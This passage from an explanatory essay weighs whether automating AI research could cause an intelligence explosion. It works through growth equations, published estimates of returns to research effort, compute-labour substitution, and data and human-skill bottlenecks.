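Chollet's claim doesn't hold as a general rule. Yudkowsky points to the world economy, which has grown exponentially because people keep finding ways round shortages. He largely accepts that recent scientific progress has been linear, but blames bureaucracy, which he wouldn't expect to hold back a single AI. This is hard to test. The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017), in *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, agrees with parts of Chollet's essay but thinks science has been accelerating,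 because discoveries provide tools for making more. He also thinks that simulating a large population of average people at high speed would accelerate it further.

### Are good ideas running out?

If science needs more and more people to keep up the same pace, research must be getting harder. Thorstad compares it to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first and the ones that remain are deeper and warier. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to over 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to less than one. Chip research became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad argues that AIs doing research would have the same trouble, because the difficulty comes from the problems themselves.

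The figures for chips can also support the opposite conclusion. Over those 43 years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, an increase of roughly three million times. Sustaining that pace took only about 18 times as much research effort. Yudkowsky similarly observes that computing power has grown faster than Intel's investment in improving it. If chips had done the research themselves, and their research output had risen in line with their power, it would easily have outpaced the growing difficulty.

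Thorstad would answer that output doesn't rise in proportion to computing power. The best chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times as intelligent. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power has brought at best linear improvements in performance. The disagreement is therefore about how much extra research a company gets from a given improvement in its AI.

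Thorstad also says that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, and that believers in an explosion haven't provided it. For example, he criticizes Bostrom's suggestion in *Superintelligence* (2014) that AI might get easier to improve as it got better. Bostrom's evidence was the growth of computing power under roughly constant effort, but Thorstad points out that the effort had not been constant.

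Still, Thorstad is attacking a more extreme claim than the one that matters here, namely that growth will continue until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. In Bostrom's model, intelligence grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite after 18. Ord shows that growth can be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite. Exponential growth by itself may not amount to much. Princeton CITP points out that a savings account paying 1% interest also grows exponentially. An intelligence explosion only has to compress years of AI progress into months, and it can slow down afterwards. Thorstad accepts that declining research productivity may not be a serious problem for research that goes only a little beyond current knowledge.

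The same applies to his argument about bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process becomes almost instantaneous and the rest doesn't speed up at all, the whole process becomes at most ten times as fast. This rules out infinite growth, but ten years of AI progress in one year would still be an explosion. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) similarly argues that data shortages would slow an explosion without stopping it.

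### What would "10% more intelligent" mean?

Some critics doubt that intelligence is a single thing that a machine could have more of. A model as uneven as GPT-5 has no obvious place on a single scale. Chalmers replies that his argument needs only some ability, such as programming, that people can give a machine more of than they have themselves, and that then helps the machine build successors with still more of it. The explosion would stay narrow unless other abilities, such as scientific reasoning, also improved.

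This reply saves the form of the argument, but the choice of scale still matters because, as Chalmers concedes, gains that are proportional on one scale won't be proportional on another. In chess, for example, the usual rating formula implies that every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by about ten. The steady rise in ratings that Thorstad calls linear is therefore also exponential growth in the odds of winning.

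Nobody can check whether returns on "intelligence" are proportional until someone chooses a unit, but researchers can measure algorithmic efficiency and how much work it takes to improve it. Chalmers's argument shows that an explosion is possible, because nothing we know of prevents machines from improving on their makers many times over. How likely it is depends on what these measurements show. Suppose that doubling algorithmic efficiency lets a company do twice as much automated research in the same time. If the next doubling takes 1.5 times as much research as the last one, it will arrive in three-quarters of the time, so progress will speed up. Progress will slow down if the next doubling takes three times as much research, because it will then take 1.5 times as long.

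## When would self-improvement speed up, and when would it fade?

Once AI systems do the research, the pace of progress depends on how much extra research each improvement makes possible and how much harder the next improvement is to find. In 1995, the economist Charles Jones combined these two effects in an equation to explain how new ideas make a whole economy more productive. Most recent attempts to calculate whether an intelligence explosion would happen apply much the same equation to AI.

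### The growth equation

Chan and colleagues write it as

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here *A* is the quality of AI software, and dA/dt is how fast it is rising. In practice, *A* usually means algorithmic efficiency, so it doubles when a given ability takes half as much compute. *E* is the amount of research labour, counted in human researchers or their AI equivalents. Dividing both sides by *A* gives a version that is easier to read:

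growth rate of A = E^λ ÷ A^β

λ (lambda) describes the gain from having more researchers at once. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they are only 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate work or wait for one another's results. β (beta) describes how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each time the software doubles in quality, the same researchers improve it at half the previous rate. If β were 0, ideas would never get harder to find.

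With a fixed number of researchers, progress slows whenever β is above 0. Suppose that β is 1 and a team takes one year to double the efficiency of its software. The next doubling takes two years, and the one after that takes four. Companies have avoided this slowdown partly by hiring. If research labour grows at a steady rate, the equation predicts that software quality will eventually grow at a steady rate too. The second rate divided by the first is

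r = λ ÷ β

Economists use *r*, the returns to research effort, to measure how many times software doubles in quality each time research labour doubles. If *r* is 1.5, software quality doubles one and a half times. If *r* is 0.5, research labour has to double twice for software quality to double once.

### What full automation changes

When AI does all the research, a company can expand its research labour without hiring anyone. Chan and colleagues consider two ways this could happen with a fixed stock of chips. In the first, better algorithms reduce the compute needed to run AI. Doubling this efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so *E* doubles when *A* does.

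In the second, better algorithms make AI cheaper to train, and the company uses the savings to train a more capable model. If doubling training efficiency produces AI researchers that are each worth two of the old ones, *E* again doubles when *A* does. Chan and colleagues admit this assumption is questionable, since nobody knows how many less capable researchers a more capable one is worth.

Either way, *E* is proportional to *A*. Putting this into the equation gives

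growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β)

where *c* is a constant. If λ is bigger than β, so that *r* is above 1, every improvement raises the growth rate and progress accelerates. If *r* is exactly 1, the growth rate stays the same. If *r* is below 1, the growth rate falls, though software keeps getting better. With λ equal to 1, for example, *r* is 1.7 if each doubling of efficiency takes 1.5 times as much research as the last, and 0.63 if it takes three times as much.

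The requirement that *r* exceed 1 is a special case of Cunningham and colleagues' condition, *a* + (*b* × *c*) > 1. In the standard model, *a* is 1 − β, *b* is λ, and *c* is 1 because research labour rises in proportion to efficiency.

Ord uses *r* for a different quantity, the exponent 1 + λ − β. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, the returns to research effort are 1.5 but Ord's *r* is 1.2. The two numbers always fall on the same side of 1, so either one shows whether progress accelerates, but their sizes aren't directly comparable.

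### Estimates from chess, vision and language

The simplest way to estimate *r* is to divide the growth rate of a technology by the growth rate of the research behind it. From 1948 to 2014, American productivity grew by 1.41% a year and research effort by 5.15%, which gives an *r* of about 0.27. If AI research had a similar *r*, self-improvement would fade quickly.

Software seems to have higher returns, but the estimates depend on the method. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) shows this with the chess program Stockfish. Between 2013 and 2024, Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year, while the number of tests its developers ran grew by 23% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an *r* of 2.4. But simple division can mislead when growth is uneven, and Stockfish improved suddenly in 2020 when its developers added a small neural network. A statistical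 model that allows for such jumps gives a λ of 0.39, a β of 0.48 and an *r* of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The same records can therefore put Stockfish above or below the threshold. The records also count tests, which measure experiments more directly than they measure people.

For four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of improvement over several years. They combined this rate with broad initial assumptions about λ and β, and used the number of authors publishing in each field to approximate research labour. Their central estimates of *r* were all above 1, but three of the four ranges extended below 1.

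Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, brought this approach into the debate about automated AI research. Estimates of software progress in language models suggested that training efficiency doubled about every eight months, while the cost of running a model of given ability halved about every 3.6 months. The first figure left out improvements made after a model's initial training, and the second included the effects of cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins. They settled on a doubling time of about six months for both kinds of efficiency. They then compared rates of improvement in several fields with the growth in the number of researchers, and concluded that *r* was probably above 1, with a range of 1 to 4.

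Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, applied the method of Erdil and colleagues to computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns by trial and error. They used the number of published papers as a stand-in for research effort. Their central estimates range from about 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% interval is widest for reinforcement learning, from 0.38 to 2.71, and only the interval for language models is entirely above 1.

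| Field | Source | Central estimate of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within fixed limits) | Erdil and colleagues | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Computer vision | Erdil and colleagues | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | Erdil and colleagues | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
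| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| SAT solvers (programs for logic puzzles) | Erdil and colleagues | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |

The range for chess is a 95% interval, and the others are 90% intervals.

Language models matter most here, and their interval is the most favourable of the three that Ho and Whitfill report. But Ho and Whitfill also measured research inputs more directly, using OpenAI's staff and its spending on compute since late 2022. Weighted by their shares of the research budget, these inputs doubled about 1.66 times a year. The efficiency of language models doubled about 1.59 times a year, which makes *r* about 0.96. This is half the estimate from counting papers, and it is below the threshold rather than above it.

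Even that figure is too high if AI researchers need more chips for their experiments. Ho and Whitfill calculate that a fixed supply of experimental compute could cut each of their estimates to a third of its value, putting them all below 1. Whitfill and Wu study this problem directly in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

### Ten times as fast in 17 months

Chan and colleagues calculate how quickly progress would accelerate if the estimates from counting papers were right and nothing else slowed it. Averaging the three fields gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so *r* is about 1.39. The difference between λ and β is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality would make progress 2^0.39, or 1.31, times as fast, and the next doubling would take 76% as long.

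They assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, based on a recent estimate of how fast training efficiency is improving. The second takes 3.4 months, the third 2.6, and so on. After nine doublings, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. The total time is

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

The same nine doublings would have taken more than three years at the old pace. From then on, progress that used to take a year takes about five weeks.

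This schedule depends on a λ of 1.40, which the theory normally rules out. At that value, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Jones's model holds λ at or below 1 because adding people usually leads to some duplicated work. Ho and Whitfill themselves call values above 1 unrealistic. Such estimates arise because the data can't separate λ from β. If research labour and software quality both grow steadily, a λ of 1.4 with a β of 1 fits as well as a λ of 0.7 with a β of 0.5. For computer vision, Erdil and colleagues find that λ could be anywhere from 0.29 to 6.02.

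The ratio *r* may still be about right even if λ and β are not, but it only determines whether progress accelerates. How much progress accelerates with each doubling depends on the difference between λ and β, which shrinks if both are smaller and the ratio stays the same. With λ at 1 and the same *r*, β is 0.72 and the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months. The table below repeats the calculation for other values, always with a first doubling of 4.5 months.

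| *r* | λ | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Doublings until progress is ten times as fast | Time taken | Gain in efficiency by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.39 | 1.40 | 76% | 9 | 17 months | 500-fold |
| 1.39 | 1.00 | 82% | 12 | 23 months | 4,000-fold |
| 1.39 | 0.50 | 91% | 24 | 44 months | 17 million-fold |
| 1.07 | 1.00 | 96% | 51 | 7.6 years | 2 million billion-fold |

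Correcting λ to 1 makes little practical difference, because a tenfold speed-up within two years would still lead to an explosion. The bottom two rows are much less plausible, because software would probably reach some limit long before it became millions of times as efficient, let alone millions of billions. So an *r* only slightly above 1 would make acceleration self-sustaining but might never produce an explosion.

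### A sudden jump, followed by a slow fade

An explosion might also happen with *r* below 1. The 17-month schedule starts from today's pace, but automation could raise the pace a lot before the loop has time to compound. Eth and Davidson's rough guess is that efficiency might double every month or two once a company has millions of automated researchers. From there, *r* determines whether progress speeds up or slows down.

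If automation multiplied a company's research labour by a thousand, then with the values for Stockfish (*r* = 0.83 and λ = 0.39), progress would become about 15 times as fast. It would then slow gradually, with each doubling taking only 6% longer than the last. The first ten doublings would take about four months in total, compared with almost four years at the previous pace of one every 4.5 months.

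That would compress years of progress into months, but progress would be fastest at the start, so it wouldn't meet Chan and colleagues' requirement that an explosion involve self-sustaining acceleration. In practice, automation would probably arrive in stages, and the new researchers would have to share the same chips for experiments, so the jump would be smaller and less sudden. Still, an estimate of *r* can't settle the question by itself, because the outcome also depends on the size of the initial jump, which may largely make up for a low *r*, and on whether progress soon hits a limit, which may happen even if *r* is high.

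The equation is also least reliable for jumps like this. Economists have tested it on research that grows by a few percent a year, and it sets no limit on how many people can usefully work at once. Ho and Whitfill point out that if the equation is taken literally, infinitely many brilliant researchers could make infinite progress in five minutes. Real researchers have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

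### Why the estimates may mislead

The biggest reason to think estimates of *r* are too high is that compute grew rapidly over the years they cover. Some algorithms only work well with a lot of compute. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Gundlach and others, which found that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, saves a lot of compute in large training runs but fairly little in small ones. Some of the measured progress in algorithms may therefore have depended on having more chips, and that part would slow if the number of chips were fixed.

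Davidson similarly argues that researchers would run out of easy discoveries sooner in a software explosion, because the scale of their hardware would stay fixed. In the past, each increase in hardware let them look for algorithms at a scale that nobody had explored. Davidson compares two estimates for image recognition. Epoch AI estimates that efficiency doubles every 9 months, while OpenAI, which holds the level of ability fixed, estimates 16 months. Replacing the first with the second would cut an *r* of 1.44 for computer vision to about 0.8, enough to turn acceleration into a slowdown. The two estimates cover somewhat different years, though, so some of the gap may not come from hardware.

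Counting authors or papers could bias the estimates in either direction. A count of language-model papers leaves out discoveries made elsewhere. For example, language models rely on "residual connections", which let information skip parts of a network and owe a lot to computer vision research. Counting all computer vision papers would include that research, but it would also add thousands of papers that have nothing to do with language. The effect on *r* depends on how fast the missing research grew. Ho and Whitfill suspect that academic research has grown more slowly than research at AI companies. If so, a measure based only on companies overstates the growth in effort, and the true *r* is higher than 0.96.

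Another reason *r* might be higher is that most estimates leave out progress after a model's initial training, such as further training on particular skills and better software tools around the model. According to Eth and Davidson, a single innovation of this kind often improves performance in a particular domain as much as five times the training compute would. More capable AI researchers might also contribute more than the equation assumes. If no number of mediocre researchers could replace one genius, an AI that reached the genius's level would add more than any number of extra copies of its predecessor.

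Counting papers may therefore overstate the returns at a fixed scale of compute, while counting only efficiency gains may understate what better models contribute. Nobody knows which error is bigger, so Ho and Whitfill want AI companies and researchers to run experiments, such as giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much each group discovers. They concede that testing whether ideas work at the largest scale would require the largest training runs, which few organisations can afford.

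### Cheaper AI or more capable AI?

The standard model leaves out much of what people mean by an intelligence explosion. If *A* measures how cheaply a company can run its AI, the model describes a growing number of AI researchers whose abilities never improve. Ord calls this an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion. In a capability explosion, AI would rapidly become able to do things that earlier AI could not. Ho and Whitfill note that even infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would arguably have little effect on the world.

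Companies can to some extent convert efficiency gains into new abilities, and vice versa. Eth and Davidson compare two OpenAI releases that followed GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly did the same things faster and more cheaply, while GPT-4 could do more. Developers were generally much more excited about releases like GPT-4, and Eth and Davidson think new abilities have mattered more than savings. Ord considers the efficiency model a lower bound, since AI researchers could always work on making their successors more intelligent instead. This bound holds only if the AI can already do all the research; otherwise, making it cheaper may not be enough.

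*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) replaces the single measure of software quality with two. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work AI gets done on those tasks per unit of inference compute. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough, and extra progress in one can't make up for too little in the other.

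If efficiency improves quickly but capability doesn't, AI finishes its own tasks almost instantly but then has to wait for people to do the rest. If capability improves quickly but efficiency doesn't, AI can do nearly every task, but the company's chips can run only a fixed number of AI researchers, who must cover more and more tasks. Because ideas keep getting harder to find, their progress gradually slows, as it would for a fixed human staff.

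Each kind of progress therefore has its own *r*, and both must be above 1. To estimate *r* for efficiency, Tadepalli combines four measurements of how much less compute AI needs for the same performance. Together they imply that efficiency doubled 1.33 times a year. The number of staff at leading AI companies doubled about 1.24 times a year, so *r* is 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

Capability is harder to measure because nobody outside the companies has a full list of research tasks. Tadepalli uses the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that an AI system completes in half of its attempts. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found that the time horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to better software and the rest to more compute. Given how task lengths vary in METR's tests, each doubling would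 let AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. This makes *r* for capability 3.45, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

The capability estimate makes the strong assumptions that a model can do every task below a certain length and none above it, and that long tasks are about as common in real AI research as among METR's 96 test tasks. If the work left to people, such as deciding which ideas deserve scarce chips, is hard for some reason other than length, AI could take it over much more slowly. But in Tadepalli's model, progress can accelerate without AI ever doing every task, as long as the share left to people shrinks fast enough.

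Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with different plausible input values. Both conditions held in 49% of them. Only efficiency was too slow in 37%, only capability was too slow in 7%, and both were too slow in the remaining 7%. Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion, because that figure depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. The model also leaves out shortages of compute for training or experiments.

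A more robust finding is that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, since it had the lower *r* in 80% of the simulations. This is surprising because most doubts about automated research concern what AI still can't do. It also makes the rate of efficiency progress especially important. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress led to an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

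Researchers disagree on that number even for the recent past. Tadepalli's central figure implies that efficiency doubles about every nine months, while Chan and colleagues start their 17-month schedule with a doubling time of 4.5 months. With the same growth in staff, the faster rate would raise *r* for efficiency from 1.07 to about 2.1.

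## Would a shortage of compute, data or human skill stop the loop?

The growth equation counts only researchers, but researchers also need chips to test ideas, data to train models, and good judgement about what to try. A company can't necessarily get more of these by running more copies of its AI. If every useful experiment takes a thousand chips and the company has no more chips than before, a million new AI researchers will spend most of their time waiting for chips.

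How much the queue matters depends on what they can achieve while they wait. They might think harder about which experiments are worth running, or find ways to learn the same thing from smaller ones. Or they might have little useful work to do until the results come in.

### A hundred times the labour, the same chips

Economists call two inputs substitutes if plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and complements if each is of little use without the other. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one can replace the other. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, a company trying to keep its costs down will use σ% more compute per researcher. If σ is 0, the company needs the two in fixed proportions. Compute and labour are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

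A standard formula shows what this means for research. If experimental compute *K* and research labour *E* start with equal weight, then

research output = (½K^p + ½E^p)^(1/p), where p = 1 − 1/σ

Equal weight means that, at the start, 1% more of either input raises output by about half a percent. Suppose that both start at 1, and automation then raises labour to 100 while experimental compute stays at 1. If σ is 0.5, *p* is −1 and research output is

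1 ÷ (½ + ½ × 1/100) ≈ 2

If σ is 1, output is the square root of *K* × *E*, which is 10. If σ is 2, *p* is ½ and output is (½ + ½ × 10)², or about 30.

| Elasticity of substitution | Research output with 100 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 512 |
| 1 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 30 | No limit |

If σ is 0.5, the first hundredfold increase in labour achieves nearly all the possible gains, so a second would add almost nothing. At 0.9, compute and labour are still complements and the gains still have a ceiling, but it is so high that 100 times the labour achieves nearly as much as it would at 1. So if σ is just below 1, an explosion could still happen before a shortage of compute ended it.

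The result also depends on the starting weight of each input. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company spends its research budget efficiently, each input's weight equals its share of the spending. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. With a weight of one-third for labour and a σ of 1, 100 times the labour produces only 4.6 times the research. These shares can change fast. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

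Whitfill and Wu work out how σ affects the feedback loop when AI can fully replace human researchers and the number of chips is fixed. If σ is above 1, progress accelerates as long as *r* is above 1, the usual condition. If σ is exactly 1, *r* multiplied by labour's weight has to exceed 1. With equal weights, *r* must therefore be above 2, which is higher than any central estimate for AI research. If σ is below 1, lasting acceleration requires a negative β, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. In that case, a fixed team of human researchers would already be speeding up without AI. Whitfill and Wu think a negative β is fairly implausible.

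### Four companies, two answers

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu gathered 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or the Chinese company DeepSeek. They estimated each company's headcount, average pay, research compute and the price it paid for compute. Some pay figures come from financial statements, and others from job adverts and salary websites. For the price of compute, they used the cost of renting the chips that each company was probably using.

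Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over this period. The more a company responds by using extra compute per employee, the more easily compute must be able to replace labour:

log(compute per employee) = constant + σ × log(pay ÷ price of compute)

Fitting this equation gives a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At that value, if pay doubles relative to the price of compute, a company uses about six times as much compute per employee. Compute and labour would be strong substitutes, and a fixed stock of chips would not prevent an explosion.

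In their second version, Whitfill and Wu measure a company's research compute by the number of training runs it allows near the size of the company's largest models, instead of by the number of calculations. If research compute grows tenfold and the largest models also take ten times as much compute to train, the company can run no more of these experiments than before. Adding training compute to the equation to allow for this gives a σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from 0. If σ were 0, extra researchers would achieve nothing without more of these experiments.

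The two versions disagree because calculations got cheaper while frontier-size experiments got more expensive. Suppose the price of a calculation falls to a tenth but the largest training runs become 1,000 times bigger. A full-size experiment then costs 100 times as much. Meanwhile, compute takes up a growing share of research spending and salaries a shrinking one. If companies need calculations, they are spending a bigger share on something that has become cheaper, so they must be using it to replace labour. If they need full-size experiments, that bigger share is going to something that has become more expensive, so they must find it hard to replace with labour.

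Whitfill and Wu also repeated the analysis with different data and methods:

| Data or method | σ, counting calculations | σ, counting near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Only 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Leaving out 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wage levels used to isolate the effect of pay | 2.77 | 0.13 |

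They say the checks give qualitatively similar results, but calculating compute prices differently lowers the first estimate from well above 1 to slightly below 1. That lower estimate has a standard error of 0.10, so the true value could easily be 1. Every version of the second estimate is far below 1.

That consistency is less reassuring than it looks, because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. Based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024, they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. That ratio is hard to reconcile with an Epoch AI estimate, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, that only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to final training runs. A constant error in the ratio wouldn't change σ. But if the true ratio changed over the years, both estimates could be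 wrong. The second could be badly wrong, because the assumption implies that the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run never changed.

The first version uses better data but also has a problem. Adding the size of training runs to the equation changed σ completely, which shouldn't have happened if raw compute were the right measure. Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two versions, and their data provide little basis for choosing.

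### Do experiments have to grow with the models?

Chan and colleagues conclude from this limited evidence that a software explosion is impossible if the compute needed for experiments grows in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody outside the AI companies knows whether it does.

One reason to think a shortage of compute would stop the loop is that many good ideas work well only in big models. Tadepalli cites research by Gundlach and others, who retrained older designs with and without particular innovations. Between 2012 and 2023, the innovations they could account for made training 6,930 times as efficient at the largest scale. Changes whose benefits depend on scale contributed a factor of 2,700, and improvements that help equally at any size contributed only about 2.6. A company that tested ideas only on tiny models could therefore easily have discarded its best ones.

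Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example of what this could mean for an explosion. Suppose a model's capability is its training compute *T* multiplied by the smaller of *T* and the quality of its algorithms. With *T* at 10, better algorithms raise capability until their quality also reaches 10. After that, capability stays at 100, however good the algorithms get, until the company gets more chips.

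They also offer a less discouraging explanation of the same history. Developers may have found algorithms that suit large models because they knew they would soon have enough compute to use them. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for improvements that work at the existing scale, though nobody knows how many of these remain to be found.

The main counterargument is that developers already learn a lot from small experiments. They train a series of small models, measure how performance improves with size, and extend the curve to predict how well a much bigger model will perform. Chan and colleagues think more research could plausibly improve these predictions. If experiments a thousandth of the size were just as informative, a company could run a thousand times as many.

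However, Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed advantage of this kind doesn't change the conditions for an explosion, because it raises the number of useful experiments only once. To avoid being slowed down by the shortage of compute, AI researchers would have to learn from smaller and smaller experiments, going from a thousandth of the full size to a ten-thousandth and so on.

Eth and Davidson suggest another solution, in which better algorithms reduce the compute that experiments need. If a new method halves the compute needed to train any given model, a company can test two models as good as today's with the compute it used to need for one. But the company will also use the method to train a better model in its next big training run. If useful tests have to resemble that run, as Whitfill and Wu assume in their second version, each test will still need as many chips as before. So Eth and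 Davidson's solution works only if experiments on models that have fallen behind the frontier remain informative.

Past spending may also be a poor guide to a software explosion, because the largest training runs would stop growing once the number of chips was fixed. Companies could then run as many full-size experiments as before, with far more researchers to plan them and interpret the results. No company has ever had 100 times as many good researchers per experiment, so it's unclear how much more a company would learn that way.

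Cunningham and colleagues propose that AI companies find out by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute, then measuring how much progress each team makes. Using AI labour instead of human labour would make the experiment cheaper. Companies could also ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both, which would be cheaper still.

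The survey would work better with larger changes in the number of researchers. With equal weights, doubling the researchers raises output by 33% if σ is 0.5, by 41% if it is 1 and by 46% if it is 2, and few managers could guess precisely enough to tell these apart. Ten times the researchers would raise output 1.8-fold, 3.2-fold or 4.3-fold for the same values of σ. Companies could also check their records to see how often the ideas that did best in small tests still did best in big ones. If small tests remained a reliable way to find the best ideas as frontier models grew, experiments would not have to grow with them.

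### The work that AI can't do

A shortage of human skill could hold research back just as a shortage of chips could. The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones made a version of this argument about economic growth. An economy depends on many tasks, and machines can become almost infinitely productive at some of them without making the others any easier. The essential tasks where productivity improves slowly then limit growth, even if they were once a small part of the work.

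Tadepalli applies their model to AI research. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the human researchers can all move to the other 10%. But if research needs every task in fixed proportions, its output can rise at most tenfold, however many AI researchers the company runs.

The limit is higher if extra work on one task can partly make up for too little work on another. For example, a company that is short of people to choose between ideas might let its AI test more of them. Tadepalli uses an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.61, which raises the limits considerably:

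| Share of tasks that AI can do | Maximum research output, fixed proportions | Maximum research output, elasticity of 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 6 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 370 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 130,000 times |

These figures assume unlimited AI labour and leave out experimental compute, so real gains would be much smaller. The elasticity of 0.61 also comes from a model of the wider economy, and nobody has measured it inside an AI company. But the table shows that a large speed-up could happen before a few hard-to-automate tasks stopped it.

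For the acceleration to last, AI has to keep taking over the remaining tasks. With an elasticity of 0.61, Tadepalli's condition requires the share of work left to people to fall by at least 24% each time cumulative research effort doubles. With fixed proportions, it must fall by at least half. Tadepalli's central estimate is that it falls by about 60%, which is fast enough in either case unless the remaining tasks are hard for some reason other than their length.

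The human skill usually named as a possible bottleneck is research taste, or judgement about which ideas are worth testing. Tadepalli points out that the standard growth equation implies that some number of first-year computer science students would together be better at AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. That is hard to believe, because a thousand students might run a thousand experiments without thinking of the important one.

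Taste also affects how much a shortage of chips matters. A researcher who can tell in advance which nine out of ten experiments will fail needs only a tenth of the compute to make the same discoveries. Human judgement and experimental compute would both be scarce if AI remained worse than people at this, but the same chips could support much faster progress if AI became much better than people. Tadepalli models superhuman taste only as an efficiency gain on a task that AI can already do, so the model leaves out an explosion driven by better taste.

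A lack of clear ways to score some work might also stop the loop. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work that is easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster, because a computer can measure the speed within minutes. Finding a better basic design for future models is harder, because testing a design may take an expensive training run.

If AI improves only the parts of the process that are easy to check, it may produce what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose that training requires two processes, each using half the compute, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient. The total compute needed falls from 1 to

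½ + ½ × 1/100 = 0.505

Overall efficiency therefore only doubles, and further work on the same process achieves almost nothing. Some improvements also have natural limits. If a program already uses a chip at half its maximum speed, research can at most double the program's speed on that chip.

Cunningham and Shetty describe a similar problem by modelling AI research as apple-picking. An AI can reach all the apples up to a certain height, and it quickly picks the easy ones that people never got round to. Progress then slows until a better AI can reach higher. An explosion depends on whether the apples each AI picks are enough to produce the next, taller AI.

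In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) consider several kinds of research at once. Better software helps people design chips, better chips help people improve software, and a richer economy can pay for more of both. Growth becomes explosive if these loops are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. Suppose that a 1% improvement in software raises the flow of new software improvements by 0.7% and the flow of new chip improvements by 0.4%, and that the same holds with software and chips swapped. Neither field could accelerate on its own, because 0.7 is below 1. But a 1% improvement in both raises the flow in each by 1.1%, so together they accelerate.

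As Chan and colleagues explain, hard-to-automate tasks don't overturn this result as long as automation advances fast enough in both software and hardware research. A task that AI can't do for another year causes only a delay, but one that it can't do for decades sets a limit. In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to infinite growth within six years. The simulation shows how much a little automation in other fields could add, but it assumes from the start that AI can do all the software tasks.

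Chan and colleagues say there are no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they will slow progress. Anthropic has begun to collect some. According to Tadepalli, the company has divided its model research into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time it takes, and rated how far AI has automated each one. Anthropic publishes only the totals. If it published the ratings for each task every few months, outsiders could see whether the work left to humans was shrinking steadily or the same tasks remained every time. A company could also hold its human staff constant and let AI choose the experiments for some randomly selected projects. If those projects made as much progress as the others with the same compute, AI's judgment about which experiments to run would probably not be the main limit on progress.

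### Is there enough data?

Chan and colleagues cite a 2024 projection that the supply of internet text would grow too slowly to support even the existing rate of progress past 2028. An explosion would need more data sooner. Demonstrations by human experts may not fill the gap, because people may struggle to show an AI how to do something it already does better than they can.

One way to make up for a lack of human examples is to use compute to have AI systems produce synthetic data. Models already learn from checked AI solutions to maths and coding problems. As a model improves, it can solve harder problems, and those solutions become new training data.

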